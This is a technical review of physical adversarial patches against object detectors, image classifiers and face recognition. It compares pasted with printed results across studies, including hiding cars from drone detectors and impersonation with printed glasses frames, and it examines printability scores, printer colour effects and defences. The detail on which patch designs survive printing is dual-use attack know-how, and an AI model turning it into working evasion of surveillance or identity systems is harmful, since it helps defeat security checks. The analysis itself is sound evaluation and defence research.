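Laboratory tests keep the patch close to the camera, but in APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues let volunteers choose the scene. The patches were 10 inches wide, and each was designed to make a detector report a particular target object. For the pasted test, the researchers inserted every patch into 15 COCO photographs. In both tests, an attack succeeded if the detector reported the target object on the patch with a confidence above 0.30. They ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, so that detecting a real bench with a patch lying on it would not count as a successful attack.

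When patches were tested on the detector they were made for, the success rate fell from 50% when pasted digitally to 17% when printed for Faster R-CNN, from 23% to 6% for SSD and from 39% to 3% for RetinaNet. These are relative drops of 66% to 92%.

The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones typically filled about 2%. Larger patches work better in both tests, so some of the apparent loss is due to the difference in size. Braunegg and colleagues also give the results by size. Among patches filling less than a tenth of the picture, the printed ones succeeded more often against Faster R-CNN, at 15% compared with 7% for the pasted ones. This group included almost all the printed patches and a third of the pasted ones.

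One can correct for this by averaging the pasted results with the weights that each size group has in the printed photographs.

| Detector | Pasted | Pasted, weighted to the printed sizes | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% | 3% |

After this correction, the patches worked better in print against Faster R-CNN, equally well against SSD and worse against RetinaNet. Across all three detectors, the rates are about 8% pasted and 9% printed, so the difference in size could account for the whole average loss. The correction is rough and, if anything, favors the pasted patches, because even the smallest group of them filled 5% to 10% of the picture, well above the typical printed patch. The two sets of pictures also differ in where the patch was in the scene, which *Breaking the Illusion* found to matter a great deal.

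This undermines Braunegg and colleagues' view that the success rate of pasted patches is an upper limit for printed ones. The limit may hold for a patch of the same size in the same scene, but they did not test that.

Printed patches still succeed less often than pasted ones if any false detection on the patch counts as a success, whichever object the detector reports. With the same correction, the rates fall from 80% pasted to 43% printed for Faster R-CNN, from 55% to 20% for SSD and from 62% to 29% for RetinaNet. However, many of these detections may have little to do with the adversarial pattern. Detectors often reported square patches as kites and round pasted ones as doughnuts, and a plain square or disc, which neither test included, might have produced some of the same errors.

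The viewing angle had a moderate effect in the printed photographs. Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object in 21% of photographs taken from almost straight ahead, 16% of those taken at angles up to 45 degrees, and none of the nine taken from further to the side. Braunegg and colleagues had not simulated angled views when they made the patches. About a quarter of all the photographs also show a bent card.

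### Cases with little or no loss

Some patches seem to lose little effectiveness when printed, but the evidence for this has the same weaknesses as the evidence for large losses. Pintor, Angioni and Sotgiu (2023) printed the ten patches of ImageNet-Patch and put each on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon in three placements. They ran the 90 photographs through 15 classifiers and counted how often each classifier gave the patch's target label.

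Three of these classifiers were used to make the patches, and all three showed a clear loss. The success rate fell from 25.6% pasted to 10.0% printed for AlexNet, from 43.1% to 23.3% for ResNet18 and from 61.0% to 34.4% for SqueezeNet. The raw printed rates were therefore 39% to 56% of the pasted rates, and 90 photographs are enough to rule out chance.

The other twelve classifiers showed no consistent loss. The success rate was higher in print than with pasted patches for eight of them and lower for four. With Inception v3, for example, it rose from 10.6% to 15.6%. That is 14 photographs instead of the roughly ten expected from the pasted rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For one classifier trained on heavily altered images, the rate rose from 2.0% to 10.0%, or nine photographs instead of about two, which is less likely to be due to chance.

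A pattern that fools an unfamiliar model may do so through large shapes and strong colours, which should survive printing better than details tuned to one model. That would fit Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, where the simplest noise lost the least. But the choice of objects could also have produced the result. Two of the ten target labels were "banana" and "sock", and it may not take much to make a lemon look like a banana or a sandal look like a sock. The pasted test, with 5,000 varied photographs, would contain few such easy pairs.

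Printed patches look even stronger when measured by accuracy. Pasted patches lowered the accuracy of Inception v3 from 69.6% to 41.2%, while printed ones lowered it from 72.2% to 13.3%, about twice as large a fall. However, Pintor and colleagues compared only the pasted patches with random ones and had no printed control. If a printed patch covered more of the lemon than a pasted patch covers of a typical object, accuracy would fall further whatever the pattern. Testing a printed random patch would have shown whether this explains the larger fall.

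Yuan and Zhang's matched photographs are better evidence that the loss can be small, at least on average. Overall, the printed patches succeeded about 88% as often as the pasted ones.

Printed patterns can also help a classifier. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) tested patches optimised to make objects easier to recognise, printed on an ordinary inkjet printer and taped to four household objects. In phone photographs from many angles, a standard classifier's accuracy rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 67% to 83% for a model plane, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 22% to 44% for an eggnog carton. The researchers used the patches from their digital tests without adding any random changes for print.

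The percentages are consistent with only 18 photographs per object. The experiment also had no pasted version of the same scenes, so we can't calculate what share of the digital effect survived printing. Helping a classifier towards the right label is probably also easier than hiding an object, because the object itself supports that label. Still, the results make it hard to argue that cheap ink and a phone camera generally destroy such patterns.

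### The results side by side

All the ratios in this table are raw. One above 100% means that the patch had more effect in print than when pasted.

| Study | Target | Pasted result | Printed result | Control patch | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, first pattern | Stop sign against trees | Found 1 of 45 | Found 58 of 81 | None; smaller ordinary sign nearby | 28% |
| Lu and colleagues, third pattern | Stop sign against trees | Found 1 of 14 | Found 13 of 77 | None; smaller ordinary sign nearby | 81% |
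| Wu and colleagues, posters | People, YOLOv2 | AP from 63.6 to 10.7 | Weaker than pasted; values only in charts | Pasted: grey (48.0), random, painting. Printed: white, painting, upside-down | Not computable |
| Wu and colleagues, shirts | People, YOLOv2 | No success rate | About 50% success | None on shirts | Not computable |
| Biton and colleagues, DPatch attacks | Five objects, two detectors | Confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 | Confidence from 0.97 to 0.90 | None | 20–23% |
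| Biton and colleagues, naturalistic patches | Potted plant, three detectors | Confidence down 0.12 to 0.15 | Confidence down 0.03 to 0.09 | None | 25–60% |
| D’Urso and colleagues | Stop sign at 30 cm, large patches | No pasted test | Confidence down 0.32 to 0.36 | White (down 0.27) and black (down 0.23) | Not computable |
| Braunegg and colleagues | False objects, Faster R-CNN | 50% success; 9% at printed sizes | 17% success | None | 34%; about 190% at printed sizes |
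| Braunegg and colleagues | False objects, SSD | 23% success; 6% at printed sizes | 6% success | None | 26%; about 100% at printed sizes |
| Braunegg and colleagues | False objects, RetinaNet | 39% success; 8% at printed sizes | 3% success | None | 8%; about 40% at printed sizes |
| Pintor and colleagues | Three objects, ResNet18 | 43.1% success | 23.3% success | Random patches, pasted only | 54% |
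| Pintor and colleagues | Three objects, Inception v3 | 10.6% success | 15.6% success | Random patches, pasted only | 147%, within chance of 100% |

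## How much is lost when the camera is overhead

A drone or satellite is usually much farther from its target than the cameras in the ground-level tests. From 120 metres up, even a sheet that covers most of a car's roof may be only a dozen or so pixels wide, whereas software can paste the patch at any size. Two experiments with printed patches on full-sized cars reached nearly opposite results, and differences in size and preparation probably explain much of the disagreement.

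### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in the Californian desert. They collected 22 video sequences, some with printed patches in the scene and some without, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Bright sun caused glare on the Jeep, which also kicked up dust and sometimes passed behind trees.

They attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One had only its standard training on MS COCO. They trained the other three further on overhead pictures: xView, a set of satellite images with 60 object classes; COWC, a set of photographs of cars taken from aircraft; and drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert. For each version they made two patches, 160 and 320 pixels wide, using Robust DPatch, the attack that Biton and colleagues also tested. It changes the patch to increase every kind of detection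 error, so the detector may miss real objects and may also report ones that aren't there.

These are the mAP figures for pasted patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. The random patches are the controls.

| Extra training | No patch | Random, 160 pixels | Adversarial, 160 pixels | Random, 320 pixels | Adversarial, 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| xView | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
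| COWC | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Only the last two rows are much use for judging the patches, because the first two detectors hardly worked on clean pictures. On the Humvee pictures, the large random patch did not lower mAP, while the large adversarial patch cut it from 0.71 to 0.02, so the whole drop was due to the pattern. On the COWC pictures, the large random patch alone cut mAP from 0.45 to 0.27, so covering part of the picture accounts for 40% of the drop to zero.

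The Humvee result is less useful to someone hiding a vehicle than it looks. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 with the large adversarial patch. The detector still drew a box around the Humvee almost as often as before, but it also reported objects on the patch, with enough confidence to ruin its mAP. (Recall here includes low-confidence boxes, so a user with a high threshold might still have missed some Humvees.)

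For the main physical test, Hartnett and colleagues printed two 4-by-4-foot patches on matte paper, and others on smaller sheets of paper and on fabric. They fixed patches to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route, then ran all four detectors on the footage. They looked for false detections on the patch and missing detections near it, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In their example frames, a detector still labels the Jeep a truck when a 4-foot patch is on its roof.

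### Size rather than ink

To check whether they had made a mistake, Hartnett and colleagues pasted a patch into one of the desert photographs. The patch worked, so the unfamiliar scenery had not protected the Jeep. They also photographed the prints close up with a phone. The xView detector reported many false objects on an A5 print and on a 4-foot one, but none on a bare white wall. A print of random colours would have been a better control than a wall, since any busy poster might cause some false detections. When they used the phone to photograph the Jeep with several patches attached, the patches caused no false detections.

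If the close-up detections were due to the pattern, ink alone can't explain the failure, because both sets of pictures showed the same ink. Hartnett and colleagues suspected that scale was the cause. In an xView image, each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to an object 48 metres wide. The 4-foot print was about 40 times narrower. The drone was much closer than a satellite, which made up for part of that difference. But if its 1,920-pixel frame covered 150 metres of ground, for example, the print would have been only about 16 pixels wide.

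They then resized a pasted patch in software. In their example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely, and so did shrinking the background picture instead. A 160-pixel patch would shrink to 143 pixels, a change a person would barely notice. Bagley and colleagues explain that resizing can do so much damage because it mixes neighbouring colours and smooths away the fine pattern. A patch optimised at a single size may depend on that pattern.

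If shrinking a patch by about a tenth can disable it, the same patch pasted at 16 pixels would almost certainly have failed too, leaving no effect for printing to remove. Hartnett and colleagues did not report pasting the patches into the drone footage at the size of the prints. Their experiment therefore shows that a large pasted patch is a poor guide to a small print, but it can't show how much of the effect is lost to printing at a given size.

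*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, adds a result from closer range. The report comes from RAND, the US research organisation where most of the team worked, and appears to draw on the same filming. It found that from about 100 feet, printed patches disturbed two of the detectors, which drew two boxes around the Jeep instead of one. Above roughly that height the effect stopped, because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The comparison was with a bare Jeep, so a plain sheet on the roof might have split the box as well. Even so, "no frame" in the earlier paper has to mean only that no frame showed the intended effect.

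### What the failure leaves open

The most serious objection to the desert test is that the patches were hardly prepared for it. Robust DPatch can apply the random changes of EOT, but Hartnett and colleagues used this option only for the 160-pixel xView patch. They varied its size between half and double and saw no improvement. But even at half size the patch was 80 pixels wide, five times the width of the print in the example above, and the xView detector had an mAP of only 0.05 without any attack. So this one patch is weak evidence that preparation doesn't help.

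They also judged some of the results by eye. If a printed patch had lowered the detector's confidence in the Jeep from 0.9 to 0.6, the box would have stayed on the screen and the frame would probably have counted as a failure. A table of scores with and without the patch would have shown any such drop.

Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they used one type of attack, modest computing resources and detectors not optimised for the desert. They suspect that even far greater resources would not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions, but they don't claim that every physical attack on an overhead detector would fail. Their data can't confirm or refute that suspicion, because they mostly tested patches that were optimised at one size and then filmed at a very different one.

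### Printed patches that worked from 40 and 60 metres

Better-prepared patches had already worked when filmed from above. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a YOLOv3 car detector that they had trained on COWC. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They used these photographs to optimise separate patches for each site, matched to the height and surroundings in which they would later be filmed.

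They adapted the method of Thys and colleagues, with its random changes and its penalties for abrupt colour changes and unprintable colours, and tried two designs:

- a roof patch of about 1.19 by 0.84 metres, which is slightly smaller than the 4-foot prints in the desert
- three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car

The strips are more practical because an attacker can lay them out in advance and drive the car into place without attaching anything to it. Du and colleagues printed both designs on coated paper and filmed them with three of their own cars, which were grey, white and blue.

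The same printed results appear in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee (2026). The text describes the filming as if it belonged to the new study, but the table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven values are identical to theirs. The totals of 5,225 frames for the street and 2,126 for the car park also equal the sums of the 2021 counts with and without patches. The printed measurements are therefore the work of Du and colleagues, who released them in 2021 and presented them at a conference in 2022. Woo and Lee contributed a new pasted test with newly optimised patches, so the pasted and printed figures in their paper come from different patches.

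Shrestha and colleagues, who tested printed decals on model cars, cite the 2021 study as an example of successful transfer to print and the 2026 paper as an example of a large gap between digital and printed results. Both papers use the same set of printed measurements, so they are not independent evidence about printed patches.

### The strips lose their lead

Both papers report a percentage reduction in objectness for pasted patches and a ratio of average scores for printed ones. Subtracting the reduction from 100% gives a roughly comparable ratio. Woo and Lee's pasted strips reduced objectness by 85.51%, which leaves a ratio of about 0.145. Their roof patch reduced it by 72.59%, which leaves about 0.274.

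The table shows what share of the objectness score remained on the side street, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The printed results are for parked cars in the sun, the only condition in which Du and colleagues filmed both designs.

| Patch | Pasted, Du and colleagues | Pasted, Woo and Lee | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, on the roof | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.251 | 0.285 |
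| Adversarial strips, around the car | 0.186 | 0.145 | 0.429 | 0.748 |
| Random, on the roof | 0.710 | 0.709 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random strips, around the car | 0.780 | 0.794 | Not tested | Not tested |

The pasted strips were clearly stronger than the pasted roof patch in both studies, but the printed roof patch was clearly stronger than the printed strips on both cars. Du and colleagues had already pointed out this reversal in 2021.

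The roof patch lost essentially nothing when printed and filmed on the street. Its printed ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.343 across all street conditions, including shade and moving cars, and the pasted figure falls within that range. The strips lost much more, and in the 2021 data their printed effect was about 70% of their pasted effect on the grey car and 31% on the white one. These are raw ratios because nobody filmed a printed random patch.

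The difference can decide whether the detector reports the car. If a bare car scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a ratio of 0.285 lowers the score to 0.26, and the detector misses the car. A ratio of 0.748 lowers it only to 0.67, which is still above the threshold.

Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to what each design covers. The strips disturb the background that the detector uses to recognise a car, such as the road surface and shadows, and software places them exactly in position every time. On a real street, a strip may lie slightly out of place, or the car may hide part of it when the camera is off to the side. The roof patch is attached to the car and stays in view.

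That is plausible, but neither study tested it. Du and colleagues could have pasted the strips a few centimetres out of position, or with one partly hidden, to see whether the score rose to that of the printed strips. The width of the strips may matter too. The COWC training pictures have a resolution of 15 cm of ground per pixel. At that resolution, a 20 cm strip is little more than one pixel wide, while the roof patch is about eight pixels by six, so slight blur would mix much of the strip with the road beside it. Either explanation, or both, could account for the reversal.

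The reversal also rests on only two cars in one street. The strips did much worse on the white car than on the grey one, so results can vary a lot between cars. But the roof patch did far better on both cars, and measurement noise is unlikely to explain that.

The ranking of the pasted designs also depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's test, the strips did better on objectness, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly further, to 5.98% compared with 7.46% for the strips. Judging by mAP alone would have favored the roof patch, which later did better in print. This may be luck, since the difference is small and in the 2021 study the strips were stronger by average precision as well.

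### A car park where the best pasted result failed

Du and colleagues tested only the roof patch in the car park, because there was no room for strips between the parked cars. The pasted patch reduced objectness by 87.8%, the best result in their study. The printed patch reduced it by 79.2% for the blue car in the shade, 49.1% for the grey car in the sun and 25.4% for the white car in the sun.

Pasted random patches in the same car park left a ratio of 0.487, so the grey and white cars with printed adversarial patches on their roofs kept more of their score than cars with pasted random ones. Printing also reversed the ranking of the two adversarial patches. The car-park patch looked much stronger than the street patch when pasted, with ratios of 0.122 and 0.288, but the street patch was far stronger in print on the same grey and white cars in the sun.

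Height may be part of the reason, as the drone was 20 metres higher than the balcony. But the pasted test was also unusually favourable to the patch. Du and colleagues' software put a patch on every car the detector had found in a picture, whereas only three of the real cars had one. Woo and Lee left the car park out of their pasted tests because patches on closely parked cars interfere with one another. If a car's score falls partly because of the patches on its neighbours, a pasted test will exaggerate what one printed patch can do. That would also help explain why even random patches were so effective there. A tester could check this by pasting the patch onto one car at a time.

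The blue car is hard to compare with the others because it was in the shade and the detector's confidence in it was already lower without a patch.

### Choosing between attacks and defences

The two street designs changed order when printed, so anyone who chose between them by pasted objectness would have printed the strips and ended up with the weaker attack. Multiplying every pasted score by a constant such as 0.6 can't correct this, because it leaves the order unchanged. That correction would work only if every patch lost the same share of its effect in print.

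The error can be more serious for a defender. Suppose defence A makes only the strips harmless, defence B makes only the roof patches harmless, and the attacker uses whichever design still works. These objectness reductions would remain, based on Du and colleagues' street results.

| Defence | Attack that still works | Reduction, pasted | Reduction, printed on the grey car | Reduction, printed on the white car |
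|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stops the strips | Roof patch | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| B, stops the roof patch | Strips | 81% | 57% | 25% |

Defence A scores better against pasted patches, but defence B is better against printed ones on both cars, and on the white car it leaves the attack with very little effect. Real defences are never this clear-cut, but the example shows how a benchmark of pasted patches could lead someone to protect against the wrong design. Woo and Lee recommend both training detectors to rely less on the background and looking for abnormal patterns on vehicles themselves.

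Tests with pasted patches could easily overstate how well rescaling works as a defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest running detectors on the same picture at several sizes and combining the results, since a patch is unlikely to work at all of them. A patch optimised at one size is the easiest kind for this method to defeat, so the pasted patch that failed at 89.5% of its size makes the defence look almost unbeatable. A fair test would also include patches optimised over a range of sizes, both pasted and printed.

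Researchers can also use pasted scores to choose which patches to print. Du and colleagues made some roof patches with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in sunlight, hoping that they would work better outdoors. When pasted onto street pictures, these patches reduced objectness by 60.2%, compared with 71.2% for patches made without the weather effects, so the team printed only the latter. That may have been the right choice, but no outdoor test compared the two kinds.

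Woo and Lee's figures give some reason to doubt that choice. In their pasted tests, they compared patches with and without weather training in three placements, each with and without simulated weather in the test pictures. In all six comparisons, weather training reduced objectness less but also gave a lower mAP, which means a stronger attack. Their conclusion that weather training doesn't help is based on the objectness scores.

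The same caution applies to their advice on smoothness. They made strips with different weights on the penalty for abrupt colour changes. When pasted, the strips reduced objectness by 33% with no penalty, 81% with a weight of 1, 79% with a weight of 2.5 and 47% with a weight of 40. They present a moderate weight as a balance between printability and strength, but they printed none of these patches. The very low and very high weights look like poor choices even before printing. The difference between weights of 1 and 2.5 is so small that printing could easily reverse it.

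Rankings from pasted patches sometimes still hold when the patches are filmed. Bagley and colleagues built patches from larger areas of uniform colour to survive changes in size, and report that the improvement they measured with pasted patches carried over to a screen filmed at different distances. All their patches were in the same place on the person, so placement errors could not favour one design over another as they could on the street. Pasted scores are probably most useful for comparing patches of the same size in the same position. When the candidates differ in position or width, it is safer to print the best of each kind than the top few overall.

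## What the printer does to the colours

The patches filmed in the desert seem to have failed because of their size rather than their printed colours. But a printer changes the colours of every patch, whatever distance it is filmed from. Biton and colleagues compared patch files with photographs of their prints, and their results suggest that the change can be large.

### Why some screen colours have no printed equivalent

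A screen makes colours by emitting red, green and blue light, and it can emit any one of them without the others. Paper reflects most of the light that falls on it, and the printer adds inks that absorb part of that light. Cyan ink absorbs red, magenta absorbs green and yellow absorbs blue. To print green, the printer overlays cyan and yellow, so that ideally the page reflects only green light.

Real inks also absorb some light they should reflect and reflect some they should absorb. Suppose a patch file contains pure green (0, 255, 0), and the print reflects 60% of the green light and 10% of the red and blue. If the camera records perfect white as 255, the sRGB formula gives (89, 203, 89), a much duller green. More ink would absorb more of the unwanted red and blue, but also more of the green.

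Shrestha and colleagues describe how colour-management software replaces colours outside a printer's range with colours on the edge of that range. Two different bright greens in a file can therefore print as the same green. A person would probably not miss the difference, but any border between the two greens disappears, and the attack may have depended on that border.

The paper and its finish also affect the colours. Matte paper scatters some light off its surface, which turns black into dark grey. A black area with a pixel value of 0 in the file has a value of about 39 in the photograph if it reflects 2% of the light, and about 56 if it reflects 4%. Glossy paper usually gives deeper blacks, except where the camera catches the glare. Plain office paper soaks up ink, which dulls the colours.

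The range of printable colours therefore depends on the combination of printer, ink and paper. Printers even differ enough for software to identify which one produced a page. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) attacked one such classifier in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*. Before the attack, it identified the correct laser printer for all 20 test documents. It relies more on fine dot patterns than on overall colour, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much colours vary between printers.

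### The non-printability score

The usual way to take the printer into account is the non-printability score (NPS), which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), introduced for an attack on face recognition. They printed a palette that sampled the colour space at even intervals and photographed it. The photograph contained at least 10,000 different colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones. These 30 colours form the printable set *P*. The score of a pixel with colour *p̂* is

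$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

Each colour is a triplet of red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and |*p̂* − *p*| is the distance between two colours. A patch's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. The patch maker adds this score to the loss, so the optimisation tends to produce patches with a low score.

Suppose the printable set contains only two colours, a dull red (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a dark grey (0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

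| Pixel colour | Distance to dull red | Distance to dark grey | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The score falls as the pixel gets closer to the dull red. Because the formula multiplies the distances, the score reaches zero when the two match, however far the pixel is from the other printable colours. But with a long list of colours, multiplication can also make the score tiny when none of them is close. A colour that lies 0.6 away from all 30 printable colours scores about 0.0000002, so the penalty would hardly move that pixel.

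A more serious limitation is that the NPS doesn't predict which colour will come out of the printer. The list contains the colours that the printer produced, not the colours requested. In the example, the dull red may be on the list because the printer turned a request for (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). A patch in that dull red scores zero, but if the maker sends (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to the same printer, the printed colour may be duller still, perhaps (0.65, 0.3, 0.3).

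Sharif and colleagues corrected for this separately. They made a map *m* from requested colours to printed ones, and for every patch colour *p* they sent the printer the colour *p̃* that minimised |*p* − *m*(*p̃*)|. To get the dull red in the example, they would request (1, 0, 0). The file sent to the printer therefore deliberately differs from the patch, and a tester who pastes that file by mistake is testing colours that the printed patch is not expected to have.

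Researchers who use the score don't always measure their own printer. Shrestha and colleagues note that published scores typically come from a generic colour set. A low score computed this way is weak evidence that a patch will look right on the printer someone uses.

### Printed glasses and face recognition

Sharif and colleagues first considered adding faint noise to the whole face. This worked perfectly on digital images, where it changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 levels, but printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by an average of 22.9 levels. They therefore confined the attack to eyeglass frames, where they could use much stronger colours.

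The attacks targeted three face-recognition networks, which recognised 2,622, 143 and 10 people. In the pasted tests, software coloured the glasses frames in three photographs of each of 10 or 20 people per network. Dodging, where the network takes the wearer for anyone else, succeeded every time. Impersonation of a randomly chosen person succeeded in 91.67% of attempts against the network that recognised 2,622 people and in all attempts against the other two.

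For the printed tests, three of the researchers wore paper frames attached to real glasses. The frames were printed on glossy photo paper with an inkjet printer, for about 22 cents each. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, and each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The digitally pasted frames had a 100% success rate against both networks in this table.

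| Network | Wearer | Dodging, printed | Impersonation, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% |
| 10 people | C, larger frames | 80.00% | 16.13% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% |

On average, dodging succeeded in 96% of the printed attempts and impersonation in 68%. An operator might set a minimum confidence to avoid false matches, which lowers the impersonation rate to 54%. Four of the six impersonations nearly always worked, and the other two mostly failed. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are hard for some people to imitate.

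Printed frames of the normal size did not fool the smallest network in any photograph of wearer C, who needed larger ones. Digitally pasted frames of the normal size had worked for all ten people the network was trained to recognise, including C, so C's dodging success fell from 100% to zero. Ink may not be the reason, because the pasted patterns only had to work in a few stored photographs, while the printed ones had to work across changes of pose, and only the printed attacks included smoothness and printability penalties.

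The experiment also had no control frames. In a separate pasted test against the commercial service Face++, randomly coloured glasses dodged recognition in several photographs. Part of the printed dodging rate may therefore come from wearing garish glasses of any kind. That explanation is much less likely for impersonation, where the network has to classify the wearer as one particular person.

These results also don't show how much the NPS helped. Measuring that would have required printing a second set of frames made without the penalty and the colour map.

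### Measuring a printer's colours

Before making their patches, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on the material they planned to use, scanned it and compared each scanned colour with the one in the file. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and one colour in twenty was off by about 25 or more. Average chroma, which measures how far a colour is from grey, fell by 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

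A patch may lose less colour than the chart if it uses fewer vivid colours. The scanned chart also doesn't show the effect of the scene's lighting, because the scanner lights the page with its own lamp.

*TRAP* describes a way to include that light. The researchers print a board of reference colours, photograph it where they will use the patch, and train a small neural network to convert each colour in the file to the colour it has in the photograph. The network takes three numbers (red, green and blue), passes them through two layers of 16 units and returns three numbers. It has only 387 adjustable values, so it trains quickly.

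This method can't separate the effects of the printer, the lamp and the camera, so changing the lamp makes the measurement out of date. It also treats each pixel independently, so it can't represent ink that spreads into a neighbouring area or a shadow across part of the print.

### Learning the print step from examples

A larger network can learn some of these effects by processing whole areas of a picture. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues trained one on image files paired with photographs of their prints, to turn a file into a picture that should look like the photograph. Someone designing an attack can then run every candidate through the network during optimisation, without printing it. They took more than 3,000 photographs by hand for their experiments. Jan and colleagues report that their attacks survived printing much better than earlier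 ones.

Purnekar and colleagues trained two networks of this kind with far less material. They used 100 pictures of faces, printed on one Kyocera laser printer, scanned, and cut into just under 5,000 small squares. One network needed each file aligned pixel by pixel with its scan, while the other could learn from unaligned pictures. Their output scored 0.84 and 0.87 against real scans on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

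They then attacked the printer-identifying classifier and a licence-plate detector, with and without the simulated printing. In the plate test, they changed only the pixels of the plate, printed the whole picture of the car and photographed the flat print with a phone. These are the results for the iterative attack they used on both systems. The limits column gives the largest change they allowed to any pixel, in levels out of 255.

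| Target | Attack | Limit | Success on files | Success after printing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer identification | Plain | 8 | 100% | 27.20% |
| Printer identification | With EOT | 38 | 96.39% | 75.33% |
| Printer identification | With EOT and simulated printing | 102 | 100% | 85.79% |
| Licence plates | With EOT | 16 | 95% | 57.89% |
| Licence plates | With EOT and simulated printing | 48 | 95% | 73.68% |

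Purnekar and colleagues credit the simulation with the improvement, but they also allowed the attacks that used it about three times as much change per pixel. Kurakin and colleagues had already found in 2016 that stronger noise survives printing better. The gain for licence plates is just three pictures, from 11 to 14 out of 19. Printing attacks made with and without the simulation, under the same per-pixel limit, would show what the simulation adds.

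The plate test has two other weak points. The simulator was trained on scanned faces, but the test pictures were phone photographs of cars. A fair test with flat prints also needs results for printed pictures of unaltered plates, which Purnekar and colleagues do not give.

Printer identification is harder to attack on paper than most tasks, because the attack has to remove traces of the printer and printing the page puts them back. All three attacks succeeded almost every time on files, but in print one kept about a quarter of its effect and another kept most of it. The same problem still applies to pasted patches, since a digital test is useless for choosing between attacks once they all score close to 100%.

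### When an attack works better on paper than in the file

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* used a real printer instead of a simulated one. The researchers added faint noise to six photographs, printed the altered images on a colour laser printer, photographed the sheet with a phone and ran a classifier on the phone image. They computed the loss from the phone image, adjusted the noise in the file as if the print had been a perfect copy of the file, and printed again. They repeated this 12 times for the iterative attacks.

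The adjustment works because these attacks use only the direction of each change to a pixel, and a printer rarely reverses that direction. If a pixel gets brighter in the file, it normally gets brighter on paper too, though perhaps by a different amount.

With noise of at most 4 levels, the classifier labelled this many of the six pictures correctly:

| | Files | Photographs of prints |
|---|---|---|
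| No noise | 5 | 5 |
| Noise optimised on files | 0 | 3 |
| Noise optimised through the printer | 3 | 0 |

The counts were the same with noise of up to 8 levels. With ordinary noise, the classifier gave five fewer correct answers on files than it did with the clean pictures, and two fewer on prints. The raw ratio of print losses to file losses was therefore 40%, compared with 250% for the noise optimised through the printer.

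A digital score can therefore understate an attack as well as overstate it. Noise optimised through the printer compensates for changes the printer will make, but those changes are missing from the digital file. The same could happen to a patch with colours adjusted for a particular printer. But the size of the effect may not carry over, because this experiment used faint noise rather than patches, on six flat pictures, and tested the noise with the same pictures, printer and phone used to optimise it.

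*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* calls distortion from printing the major obstacle to such attacks, partly because the printer wasn't designed for photographs. The results fit that view but don't establish it, because every print was also photographed with a hand-held phone and cropped by software. The paper mentions imperfect cropping as a reason the attack lost some of its strength.

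### Whether printable colours make a weaker patch

If printing removes almost half of a chart's colourfulness, a patch restricted to printable colours might be weaker even before it is printed. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by making two kinds of patch with 17 identical settings but different sets of allowed colours. One set was an evenly spaced grid of screen colours, and the other came from the printed chart. They made each kind three times from different random starting points and pasted the patches onto vehicles in computer-generated aerial images.

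Restricting patches to printable colours raised the success rate against some models and lowered it against others. It rose for three models that label every pixel, from 65.5% to 77.5% for DeepLabv3, from 10.6% to 14.7% for SegFormer-B0 and from 1.2% to 1.7% for SegFormer-B2. For CLIPSeg, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes, it fell by 12 percentage points with each of two prompts. It also fell for two of the four detectors, from 6.6% to 5.6% for FCOS and from 6.2% to 4.4% for YOLOv8n. For the remaining models, the difference was too small to separate from the variation between runs.

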